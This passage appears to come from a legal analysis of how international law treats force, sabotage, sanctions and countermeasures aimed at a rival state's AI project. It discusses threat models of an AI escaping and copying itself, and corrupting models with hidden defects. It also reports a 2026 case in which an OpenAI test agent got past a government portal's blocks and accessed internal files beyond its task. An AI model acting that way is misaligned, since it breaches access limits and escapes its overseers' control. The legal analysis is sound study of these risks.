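But Buchan's argument does not give the worried state a right to strike first. It covers systems that a state deploys in operations against or within other states, and who is responsible once force has occurred. Here the rival is still training its system, and no force has occurred. Buchan also deals with breaches of Article 2(4), whereas self-defence requires an armed attack, and the role of intention in an armed attack is a separate question.

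Authorities differ on whether an armed attack must be intentional. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice considered American strikes on Iranian installations that followed attacks on shipping in the Gulf. The court noted that nobody had shown that Iran laid a particular mine with the specific intention of harming American ships. Lawyers still disagree about whether this made intention a general requirement. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of cyber operations by independent experts, counts all reasonably foreseeable effects in judging whether an operation is grave enough to be an armed attack. A court could perhaps combine the two approaches by holding a careless state responsible for the damage its AI did, while finding that its carelessness was not an armed attack.

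### Private developers and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

The hypothetical case assumes that the rival state runs the project, but private companies do most leading AI work. Conduct must count as the state's before anyone can ask what the state has caused. Under the usual rule, a company's acts count as the state's if the state instructs, directs or controls them, or has given the company governmental powers. Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the Court declined to treat the Nicaraguan contras' conduct in general as American, even though the United States had financed, trained and equipped them. A government that licenses an AI laboratory and buys its products has a much looser connection to the laboratory than the United States had to the contras.

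Some states have tried to get around this problem with the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. It would let a state that suffers an armed attack by a non-state group use force against the group in another country without that country's consent, if the government there will not or cannot deal with the threat. Terranova finds the argument, sometimes only implicit, in South Africa's defence of a raid into Zambia in 1980, Israel's action in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey's operations in northern Iraq in 1996. The United States relied on it to justify killing Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. The doctrine remains controversial. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state, and a year later it left open whether the right also covers large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

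Terranova applies the "unwilling or unable" doctrine to armed groups that attack with AI weapons. She expects that many governments, especially in the poorest countries, will lack the means to stop such groups, so a powerful state could repeatedly claim a right to enter their territory. Her main proposal is to drop "unable" from the test, so that a victim state could act only where the local government was unwilling to help. She also suggests tighter regulation of AI and investment in defences against it.

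The "unwilling or unable" doctrine fits an AI developer badly. It excuses crossing a border to reach someone who has attacked or is about to attack, and a company that trains a model is in neither position. Even if a court overlooked that, the United States and China would plainly be able to close a laboratory on their territory, so the case would depend on whether they were unwilling. A government that had inspected the project and judged it safe would say it had done its duty, but the state that wanted to use force would call that a refusal to act.

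Terranova's reform would help here by protecting a poor country whose officials had failed to find a cluster of smuggled chips. Other states could still claim self-defence against a great power that chose to let its own developers continue, though few would dare to act on that claim.

### Imminence as the last chance to act

Even if a court accepted that the escaped system's future conduct could count as an armed attack by the rival, the worried state would still have to show that the attack was imminent. It would probably fail under the *Caroline* formula, because it has weeks to deliberate and several means to choose from. It also knows only when training will end, not whether the system will escape, or how soon or where it would do harm.

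Several lawyers have argued for a looser test of whether the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, wrote in 2012 that the idea of imminence would develop to meet new threats. The factors he listed include the probability of an attack, its likely scale, and whether there will be a later chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders. Most of the *Tallinn Manual's* experts also preferred a last-chance test, since a cyber attack can do its damage before anyone can respond.

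This reasoning fits the feared loss of control over AI better than it fits most military threats. If a system could copy itself to thousands of machines within hours of escaping, bombing the original data centre afterwards would not stop it. The last chance to act effectively might come before training ended, and a lawyer could argue that the time left before a particular disaster is not the right test.

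The objection is that a last-chance test removes the limit that imminence is supposed to impose. When a state's last chance comes depends as much on its own weapons and intelligence as on the other side's plans. If the rival moves its chips underground to protect them from air strikes, the last chance comes earlier, so a defensive precaution creates a reason to attack. In AI the problem would be almost permanent, because developers train stronger systems every few months and a state that was falling behind could claim that each new training run would be impossible to stop later.

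The *Tallinn Manual*'s version still requires that the attacker be clearly committed to attacking. In the invented case, the rival has not decided to attack anyone, so the worried state's claim fails under this requirement. Without the requirement, the state can show only that a danger may mature and will then be hard to stop, which is the usual argument for preventive force.

A state that used force could reply that the scale of the harm should make up for the uncertainty. If a system might kill everyone, even a one-in-ten chance is worse than most wars. This is a serious ethical argument, but as a legal rule it would let any sufficiently terrible forecast justify force, and states would make the forecasts themselves. The International Court of Justice has also asked for solid proof. In *Oil Platforms*, it called the evidence that Iran had laid a mine that struck an American warship "highly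 suggestive, but not conclusive", and found for that reason that the United States had not proved its case. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI takeover that range from negligible to even odds would be weaker evidence than that.

The rival could also claim self-defence, and its claim would be easier to justify. If its neighbour had fuelled its bombers and set a date, the rival would face an attack that was intended, imminent and clearly the act of a state. Supporters of anticipatory self-defence would have to accept that the rival could lawfully strike first. A doctrine meant to prevent a catastrophe could easily lead to a war between two frightened governments that both believed they were acting lawfully.

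### Alternatives and proportionate force

Even with a valid right of self-defence, a state worried about a rival's AI project would still have to show that force was necessary. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, treats this as a question of whether any alternative to armed force is reasonably available. The word "reasonably" helps the worried state a little, since export controls would not stop a training run whose chips are already installed, and the Security Council could not act if the rival or a state friendly to it held a veto.

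The worried state would still have other options, such as sharing its evidence, asking for inspectors or offering to pay for a delay. It could also offer to halt its own project in return. If it was training a comparable system, refusing to make that offer would badly damage its claim that it had no choice. Disabling the run without physical damage might be another option, though that also has legal problems.

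A state that bombed a data centre without first demanding a halt to the project would invite the inference that the attack was unnecessary. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court noted that the United States had complained repeatedly about mines and attacks on ships, but never about military activity on the platforms it destroyed. This suggested to the judges that the strikes had not been necessary.

Necessity also depends on whether the strike would work. If the rival kept copies of the model elsewhere, destroying one building would achieve little. If another developer was about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate for the nearest Chinese company, the attack might delay the danger by half a year at the risk of a war. Lawyers disagree on how effective force must be to count as necessary, but an attack that could not remove the danger is hard to justify as the only way to remove it.

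Proportionality limits what the worried state could strike. Most lawyers compare the force used with what is needed to stop the attack, so the defender need not use the same amount of force as the attacker. In *Oil Platforms* the Court considered the whole American operation, which had destroyed platforms and damaged or sunk several Iranian vessels. It found the operation disproportionate to the mining of one warship, which had not sunk and had lost no crew.

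By analogy, the most defensible target would be the cluster running the training, after a warning that gave staff time to leave. Striking the national power grid, a chip factory or the researchers' homes would be much harder to defend. However, the knowledge needed to rebuild the system would sit partly in the researchers' heads and in files that an attacker might not find. A government that aimed to make rebuilding impossible could use that to justify a campaign with no obvious end. For proportionality to limit the use of force, the aim would have to be narrower, such as stopping one particular training run. The law of armed conflict would separately protect civilians, however strong the claim of self-defence.

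### Whether a superintelligence project is different

A project to build superintelligence would differ from ordinary AI development in the harm it might do, but a state that feared it would still have no armed attack to respond to. The International Court of Justice gave some weight to survival in 1996, when it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. But the court was considering the means a state might use once it had a right to defend itself. It did not say that a threat to survival creates that right without an armed attack.

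The answer would change more if intelligence showed that the rival's leaders had ordered their forces to use the finished system to disable other countries' nuclear weapons and seize territory. The rival would then intend an attack and be committed to it, which would make the last-chance argument much stronger. Corn and Jensen's conclusion about ordinary development would no longer settle the matter. Evidence that strong is rare, however, and a government that only hopes to gain a decisive advantage has not ordered an attack. On the question of intent, fear of a rival's dominance gives a better basis for self-defence than fear of losing control, even though loss of control may threaten more people.

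The self-defence claim would also be stronger after an escape. If a system that a state had deployed was killing people abroad on a large scale, the harm could meet the Nicaragua threshold, and under Buchan's account that state would be responsible if it should have foreseen what happened. Imminence would not be in dispute, because the harm would already be occurring. By then, though, copies might be running in dozens of countries, including the victim's own, and the host governments might be no more to blame than the victim. Existing doctrine does not settle whether an AI that nobody controls counts as a non-state actor. The host governments would fall under the "unable" part of Terranova's test, the part she wants to remove. Most of them would have strong reasons to cooperate, so consent would often be a simpler legal basis than self-defence.

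## Sabotage, sanctions and countermeasures short of force

A government that has no lawful ground for bombing a foreign AI project still has milder options, such as refusing to sell it chips, freezing the developer's bank accounts or secretly disabling a training run. Each measure is lawful if it breaks no duty that the government owes to the other country. Otherwise the government needs a legal excuse, and the two relevant ones are countermeasures and necessity. As with self-defence, any conclusion about an AI project is an inference from these general rules.

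### Export controls and sanctions

States have no general duty to trade with one another. When the Reagan administration cut off all trade with Nicaragua in 1985, the International Court of Justice did not regard the embargo as a breach of the customary rule of non-intervention. It still found the embargo unlawful, because the United States had promised Nicaragua freedom of commerce in a 1956 treaty. A refusal to sell AI chips is therefore retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, unless it breaks a specific legal commitment.

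Most such promises are in the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main treaty on goods prohibits most export bans and requires each member to treat the others equally, so a government that licenses chips for Japan and refuses them for China needs a legal defence. The usual defence is Article XXI, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, to supplies for armed forces, or to a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States holds that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over the transit of goods. It left members wide freedom to define their security interests but decided for itself whether an emergency existed.

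The GATT's security exception more easily covers trade restrictions motivated by fear of a rival's dominance than those motivated by fear of losing control of AI. Armies use advanced chips, and serious hostility between great powers might well count as an emergency in international relations. Neither ground covers a civilian laboratory in a friendly country whose model might one day escape. A government worried about that could invoke Article XX, which permits measures necessary to protect human life. But Article XX forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries in similar conditions, so a government that cut off foreign laboratories while its own did the same work would have trouble meeting its terms.

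These arguments may never get a final ruling. China brought a WTO complaint against American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

Sanctions are harder to defend than a refusal to sell. A government may normally deny visas to a developer's staff, but freezing the developer's assets can breach an investment treaty, and freezing a central bank's reserves can breach the immunity of state property. A separate objection to American rules that stop foreign factories from selling chips made with American technology is that the United States is regulating what people do abroad.

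Many governments consider unilateral sanctions unlawful coercion and have repeatedly voted for that position at the United Nations. The International Court of Justice ruled against this view in the Nicaragua judgment, but addressed the point in a single sentence. The governments' argument is most persuasive when a sanction is meant to change the target's policy. For example, cutting off a country's banks until it closes a laboratory is an attempt to dictate its decision, while refusing to export chips withholds a benefit.

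### The argument for lawful sabotage

In their Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen rule out self-defence against ordinary Chinese AI development but conclude that the United States could lawfully sabotage some of it. They reach this conclusion by looking for a rule that the sabotage would break.

Corn and Jensen think that corrupting data would rarely have effects serious enough to violate the ban on force, the most obvious rule it might break. They observe that many lawyers have called the Stuxnet sabotage a use of force but no state has. Some governments might set the threshold lower. France and the Netherlands have declined to rule out treating a cyber operation as force even if it causes no physical damage, and the loss of a very expensive training run would test that position.

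The remaining rule is non-intervention. States are normally free to decide their own AI policy, so whether the sabotage breaks this rule depends on whether it is coercive. Corn and Jensen argue that coercion depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, corrupting the data might be coercive. They would judge each operation separately, considering where the data came from and how much it mattered at that stage of development. They also find no rule against cyber sabotage as such, just as there is none against espionage. A carefully limited operation might therefore break no rule, though they say they are not recommending one.

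This reasoning would, awkwardly, give the weaker legal argument to the state with the gravest reason for sabotage, at least where the other government has made the targeted project part of its policy. Slowing a competitor by a few months may leave its choices intact, but a state that wants to end a superintelligence project means to overrule another government's decision to allow it, which is much closer to coercion.

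Corn and Jensen's historical examples are weaker support for their case. German agents blew up munitions in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, and both superpowers routinely used sabotage during the Cold War. These episodes show that states use sabotage in peacetime, but secret operations are poor evidence of what the law permits.

Sovereignty is the larger obstacle. If entering another state's computers without permission is itself illegal, even a carefully designed operation breaks the law. Corn and Robert Taylor argued against such a rule in a 2017 article, treating sovereignty as a background principle rather than a rule that a cyber operation can violate. Many governments now hold that sovereignty is such a rule.

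### Three camps on cyber sovereignty

In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Masahiro Kurosaki (2026), a Japanese professor of international law, sorts governments into three camps. The strictest includes France and the African Union, which represents 55 states. They hold that a state violates another's sovereignty whenever it accesses that state's computer systems without authorisation, whatever it does there. Austria took a similar position in 2024, after a large cyberattack on its foreign ministry, and counted industrial espionage as a violation too.

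Most Western states, like the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, accept that sovereignty is a rule but hold that a cyber operation breaches it only by causing physical damage, stopping something from working or interfering with a function that only governments perform. Japan takes this position, which gives it some protection and leaves room for its own programme of entering and neutralising foreign systems that threaten it.

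The United Kingdom and the United States leave themselves the most freedom to conduct cyber operations. Britain does not accept that a rule of sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace and relies on a broad reading of non-intervention. The United States said in 2021 that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but did not commit itself to a rule of sovereignty. Kurosaki connects both positions to the two countries' intelligence agencies, which enter foreign networks without damaging them, a practice that would be unlawful under the French rule.

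The same act can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on whose view a judge adopts.

| Operation by one state against an AI project in another | African Union and France | Effects-based states | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model while the original keeps working | Breach of sovereignty | Probably no breach | Probably no intervention, because the theft compels no decision |
| Corrupting a model so that the defect appears later | Breach of sovereignty | Unclear until the damage appears | Probably no intervention |
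| Stopping a training run without physical damage | Breach of sovereignty | Probably a breach, through loss of function | Prohibited intervention if it coerces the state in its AI policy |
| Physically damaging the computers | Breach of sovereignty; possibly force | Breach of sovereignty; possibly force | Possibly intervention or force |

Kurosaki himself analyzes the copying and the delayed defect. The entries for the other two operations are inferences from the camps' positions. The American position is too vague to support a prediction for any of the four operations.

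The operation Corn and Jensen have in mind most closely resembles the delayed defect. The African Union would call it unlawful from the first intrusion, while a British lawyer might see no breach. A Japanese lawyer might have to wait months or years for proof of harm.

### The pull towards the stricter rule

Governments have tended to choose among these positions based on whether they expected to be the intruder or the victim. AI is changing those expectations by giving more countries something that a foreign agency might want to steal or sabotage. Kurosaki reports that by January 2026, more than 50 countries had launched nearly 130 initiatives to build AI that foreigners do not control.

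Theft shows why the looser rules would disappoint these countries. Someone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) leaves the original working, and the owner can never recall the copy. Kurosaki compares this with the 2015 theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which a former director of the CIA and the NSA called "honorable espionage work". Unlike those records, which contained information about American capabilities, a stolen model is itself a capability.

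The United States has acted as though such thefts were wrongful. It put advanced model weights under export control in a rule that it rescinded in May 2025. It also leads Pax Silica, a declaration whose 24 signatories promise to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Yet it has avoided the one legal position that would clearly make the thefts unlawful, and without an unlawful act it has no right to take countermeasures. It can still impose sanctions and indict the hackers, but Kurosaki points out that these measures penalize the thieves after the fact and do not amount to a joint finding by the allies that anyone broke international law.

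Kurosaki concludes that customary law seems to be moving towards the strict rule. The incentive he describes is real, but his evidence for the movement is weaker. A government can put weights under export control, or sign a pledge to protect them, without believing that international law forbids others to steal them. He concedes this about domestic legislation. Capable states also continue to enter one another's networks. He answers that a state leaves a rule intact if it denies breaking it, and that China denied responsibility for the theft of the personnel records and Russia denied a later breach of American agencies. But this assumes that the rule already exists, and states have good reasons to deny spying even if no law forbids it.

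The strict rule would also hinder anyone who hopes to stop dangerous AI by sabotage. It would allow the United States to call a Chinese theft of model weights unlawful and respond with countermeasures. But it would also make an American intrusion into a Chinese laboratory unlawful, however dangerous the project was, and the United States would need a legal excuse for it.

### How a countermeasure works

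The Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001, are the main statement of when international law excuses an otherwise unlawful act by a state. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of their content as customary law. Article 22 excuses such an act if it is a valid countermeasure, and Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions.

Suppose that two countries have signed a treaty limiting the size of training runs. One starts a run above the limit, and the other wants to interrupt the run through a cyber operation. The country that wants to interrupt it would have to do the following:

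1. Identify a breach by the other state (Article 49). An honest mistake is no defence, so if the run was in fact below the limit, the operation is itself unlawful.
2. Call on the other state to comply, announce the decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate (Article 52). In an urgent case it may omit the announcement and the offer if it must act at once to preserve its rights.
3. Avoid certain measures altogether (Article 50). It may not threaten or use force, violate fundamental human rights, breach a peremptory norm or interfere with diplomats and embassies.
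4. Keep the measure commensurate with the injury, given the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake (Article 51).
5. Aim to bring the other state back into compliance, without punishing it, and as far as possible choose a measure that allows normal relations to resume (Article 49).
6. End the measure when the other state complies (Article 53). It must also suspend the measure if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

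Covert sabotage is hard to reconcile with the duty to give notice. Britain said in 2018 that it did not accept a duty to warn a hostile state before every covert cyber countermeasure. Under the Articles, even a state acting urgently must demand compliance. A government could make that demand openly and carry out the operation secretly, but the target could easily guess who was responsible.

Countermeasures must allow normal relations to resume, which limits the kinds of sabotage a state could defend. A state might be able to justify pausing a training run for a week, but ruining months of work would be much harder to justify because the damage would continue after the other state had complied. Planting a hidden defect would be worse still, since it might make a powerful system more dangerous to everyone.

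Proportionality is harder to predict. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned a joint project, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river into its own canal. The Court found that Hungary had broken its treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. A country that interrupted a training run would have to show that the interruption was proportionate to the injury it had suffered, which might so far consist only of a broken promise. It would argue that Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility also takes account of the gravity of the breach, and that few breaches are graver than exceeding a limit meant to prevent human extinction. That argument seems reasonable if the treaty itself states that purpose.

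### Finding a prior breach

Without such a treaty, the first condition is the hardest to meet. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, does not specifically address the risk of extinction, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A state that wants to take countermeasures must therefore find a duty in general international law.

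The most likely source of a relevant obligation is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps so that its territory is not used to harm other states. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The Court inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, and Albania had given no warning. The Court did not find that Albania had laid them.

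The International Law Commission worked out a more detailed version in 2001 for hazardous but lawful activities. A state should assess the danger to other countries, notify them and consult them about prevention. The Commission included activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which closely matches what many researchers fear from advanced AI. But the text covers only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, and lawyers could dispute whether escaped software qualifies. If consultations fail, the host state must take its neighbour's interests into account but may still allow the activity.

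According to *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow their territory to be used to develop or deploy software agents that act without constant human supervision. The hedge is justified because governments disagree about whether such due diligence is binding in cyberspace. Members of the United Nations have endorsed a similar standard there only as a voluntary norm.

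Even a binding duty to prevent AI disasters might not justify countermeasures in time. Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. The International Court of Justice applied this to genocide in 2007, holding that a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the same reasoning governed AI, the host state would not be in breach until the disaster occurred, when countermeasures could prevent little. Some lawyers reply that due diligence concerns conduct, so a careless state can breach it even if no disaster occurs.

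A state can break duties to notify and consult before anyone suffers harm, but such a breach would support only a mild response. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to notify and negotiate with Argentina before authorising pulp mills on a shared river. The Court found no unlawful pollution, treated its finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy and let the remaining mill keep operating. By analogy, a state that hid a risky training run might face a suspension of scientific cooperation, but its secrecy alone would hardly justify sabotage.

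Druzin and colleagues argue that every state has a broader duty to regulate AI so as to reduce the risk of human extinction. They derive this duty from the precautionary principle and the right to life. The precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventive measures when the possible harm is serious and irreversible. The right to life obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. The argument does not require extinction to be likely, and they acknowledge that scientists have reached no consensus on its probability.

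If courts accepted this argument, a government that let its laboratories race without supervision would be in breach before any accident. But lawyers still dispute the content and status of the precautionary principle, as Druzin and colleagues recognise. A duty to regulate also leaves governments wide discretion over how to do it. A country that licensed its developers and tested their models could claim to have complied, even if its neighbours thought the tests useless. And the duty would bind the accuser too, so the United States could not easily invoke it against China while leaving the same risk unregulated at home.

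Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. These efforts would best support countermeasures if they produced a duty precise enough for states to agree on when a state had breached it. A numerical limit on training or a deadline for reporting an escape would meet this standard better than a general promise to develop AI safely.

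### Countermeasures by other states

A second difficulty is that countermeasures are a right of the injured state, and a risky project may not have injured any particular state. The Articles treat a breach of some treaties as injuring every party, because each party complies on the understanding that all the others will. The Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example. A treaty halting the development of superintelligence would probably work the same way, so any party could take countermeasures if another breached it.

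If the duty to regulate came from general law instead, states might owe it to the international community as a whole, as the International Court of Justice said in 2025 of customary duties to protect the climate. Any state may then demand that the offender comply. The Commission deliberately left open whether any state may also take countermeasures. Article 54 refers only to "lawful measures", a phrase that both sides of the argument can accept.

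In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that unlawful acts against El Salvador and its neighbours could justify countermeasures by the victims but not by the United States. Governments still disagree about whether states that were not directly injured may take countermeasures. Estonia said in 2019 that they could do so in support of a victim of a cyber operation, and France rejected the idea the same year. Western governments froze Russian central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some lawyers see the freeze as an example of such countermeasures, but the governments concerned have been reluctant to describe it that way.

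Miles Jackson and Federica Paddeu examined when states can collaborate in taking countermeasures in a 2024 article. Collaboration can matter in practice because a victim of unlawful cyber activity may lack the skills to respond. An ally could help with the victim's own countermeasure or take one in its own name. Canada distinguished between these in 2022. It accepted that an injured state could ask for assistance, but saw too little state practice or *opinio juris* to conclude that the law permits collective countermeasures.

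For AI, the broad view would let powerful states protect weaker ones that cannot respond themselves. It would also let any capable government decide that another country's laboratory endangered humanity and sabotage it on everyone's behalf. Requiring the victim to ask for help prevents some of that abuse, but it works poorly when the supposed victim is the whole world.

### The plea of necessity

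Necessity is an attractive excuse for a government worried about AI because it does not require a prior breach by another state. Under Article 25, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state owed the obligation, or of the international community. A state that helped create the danger cannot plead necessity, and a state whose plea succeeds may still owe compensation.

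The Commission's commentary mentions Britain's response to the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and other states did not protest. But the oil was already spilling, and the owner had abandoned the ship.

A training run that might produce an uncontrollable system is a less certain danger. In the Danube case, Hungary argued that the dams would damage its environment and water supply. The Court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain and noted that Hungary had other ways to address them. The Commission allows for some scientific uncertainty if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Current estimates of the risk from AI probably differ too much to meet that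 standard. Kurosaki thinks the plea is also a poor fit when a state's own AI has been secretly compromised, because the state would struggle to prove an imminent peril.

The plea of necessity would be strongest for a short interruption backed by strong evidence. If the developers' own tests showed a model trying to copy itself out of the laboratory, and their government refused to intervene, a foreign state could argue that pausing the system for a day was the only way to prevent an escape. The delay would do the host country little harm. A foreign state that was training a similar model under similar conditions would probably lose the argument, since it would have helped create the race that made the danger acute. Necessity could not excuse a strike that amounted to aggression, because no excuse in the Articles applies to a breach of a peremptory norm.

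### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing entered an Australian government computer system without permission. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), it may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The incident was much milder than the disasters that lead people to propose sabotage, but it is a real case to which the same rules can be applied.

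Researchers at OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal had refused some of the agent's requests and that the agent found a way round the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes an email from OpenAI, which said the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or deleted anything.

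OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to a mailbox for public tips. Officials rated the impact as low and took the portal offline on 15 September as a precaution. OpenAI told ITPro that its models "took actions we did not intend" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*).

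Australia could treat the intrusion as a breach by the United States only if the agent's conduct was attributable to the United States. OpenAI is a private company running its own test, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the US government directed it. *Governing AI Agents Globally* also says that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. The claim therefore fails even under the African Union's rule, the strictest view of sovereignty, because that rule covers unauthorised access by a state.

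If an American intelligence agency had run the same agent, France and the African Union would consider the entry alone a breach. A state that judges intrusions by their effects would find little damage or lost function apart from the test file, although Australia could argue that the intrusion forced it to take the portal offline. Britain would probably not consider it an intervention, because the agent was looking for statistics and did not compel anyone to change a policy.

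Due diligence gives Australia a slightly better argument, but still a weak one. Australia would have to show that the United States knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps, and even OpenAI did not identify the intrusion until weeks afterwards. The duty to prevent cross-border harm also generally concerns significant harm, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Australia therefore had no clear breach on which to base countermeasures. A plea of necessity would have been no stronger, because there was no imminent peril to avert by the time Australia learned of the intrusion.

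Australia had plenty of lawful options that needed neither excuse. It could investigate under its own criminal law, block the company's agents from government sites, refuse to buy OpenAI's products and complain to the United States. It took several steps of this kind. Albanese conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He also set up an urgent review and asked for advice on whether to refer the case to the federal police, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* reported. Governments take such steps against companies that may have committed an offence, so the episode is poor evidence for any new rule between states.

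A prosecution would also be difficult. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which prosecutors might struggle to prove about anyone at OpenAI. Australia may apply its law to interference with computers on its own soil, but its police cannot seize servers in California without American consent. New legislation may be more useful. The government was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, and OpenAI told a parliamentary hearing that it would welcome the requirement, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

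The hearing also made it harder for the United States to claim, after another incident, that it had not known of the risk. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. If another American agent crippled an Australian hospital system, and the US government had ignored these warnings, Australia could credibly claim that the United States had failed to exercise due diligence. It could then demand better supervision and, if the United States refused, suspend a trade concession as a countermeasure. Breaking into OpenAI's computers to disable the agent would be a last resort, and Australia would have to show that the operation was proportionate, as reversible as possible and well short of force.

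## What states accepted in earlier cases of preventive action

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for an attack on a foreign AI project. Since 1981, Israel and the United States have bombed or invaded countries they suspected of wanting nuclear weapons and, by most accounts, sabotaged their nuclear programmes. Other governments' responses to each attack, and the attackers' justifications, show whether a norm permitting such attacks was forming.

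### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet switched on. Israel's government said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs. In an early version of the last-chance argument, it also said that Israel had to strike before Iraq started the reactor, because bombing it once it was running would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel's ambassador told the Security Council that the raid was self-defence under Article 51.

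The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation of the Charter" and said that Iraq deserved redress. All fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States, according to the Council's voting record. The resolution cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well as the ban on force. Israel had never joined the treaty, but Iraq had belonged to it since 1970, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had testified that its inspections in Iraq were satisfactory. The resolution therefore called the raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system.

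The members objected for different reasons. Britain's ambassador applied the *Caroline* formula and found no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that Israel had broken the Charter only because it had not exhausted peaceful means. Her reasoning left open the possibility that a state could attack lawfully once it had exhausted them. She had also negotiated with Iraq's foreign minister to keep sanctions out of the resolution.

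Osirak is very clear evidence of what the law was, because Israel openly claimed a right to attack and every government on the Security Council rejected the claim. The General Assembly condemned the raid that November, by 109 votes to 2. But the condemnation did not stop Israel from doing it again. Prime Minister Menachem Begin promised that Israel would never let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, and his successors acted on that promise.

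### The pre-emption doctrine and Iraq

The United States tried to loosen the rule in its 2002 National Security Strategy. President George W. Bush called the policy pre-emption, which usually means striking an enemy who is about to attack, but much of what he described was preventive force.

The United States barely mentioned the doctrine in its legal case for invading Iraq in March 2003, though the invasion was the obvious occasion to use it. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, writes in Just Security that the US government claimed Iraq had materially breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution, and that this breach revived the Council's permission to use force from the 1991 Gulf War. The government mentioned defending the United States against the threat from Iraq only near the end of its letter to the Council. Britain and Australia relied on the Council's resolutions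 alone. Shortly before the invasion, the British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised his prime minister that international law recognised no broad right to pre-empt future dangers.

France, Germany, Russia, China and the Non-Aligned Movement opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US government listed nearly fifty supporting countries, but backing the war did not commit them to the doctrine of preventive action. Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the invasion illegal in 2004, when it was already clear that Iraq had not had the alleged weapons of mass destruction. A year later, the leaders of the UN's member states reaffirmed that the UN Charter was sufficient to deal with the full range of threats to peace.

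Despite the size of the war, Iraq is a weak precedent for preventive force. The United States had announced a new right to use such force, but it rested its main legal argument for the invasion on Security Council resolutions. The attorney general of Britain, its closest ally, denied that the right existed.

### The silence over Syria and Stuxnet

Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria on September 6, 2007, but did not admit it until 2018. American officials said in April 2008 that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria complained to the United Nations that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but it denied having a reactor and cleared the site. North Korea condemned the raid. The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticised Israel for bombing first and the United States for withholding its intelligence.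 Most governments, including most Arab ones, said little, and the Security Council took no action.

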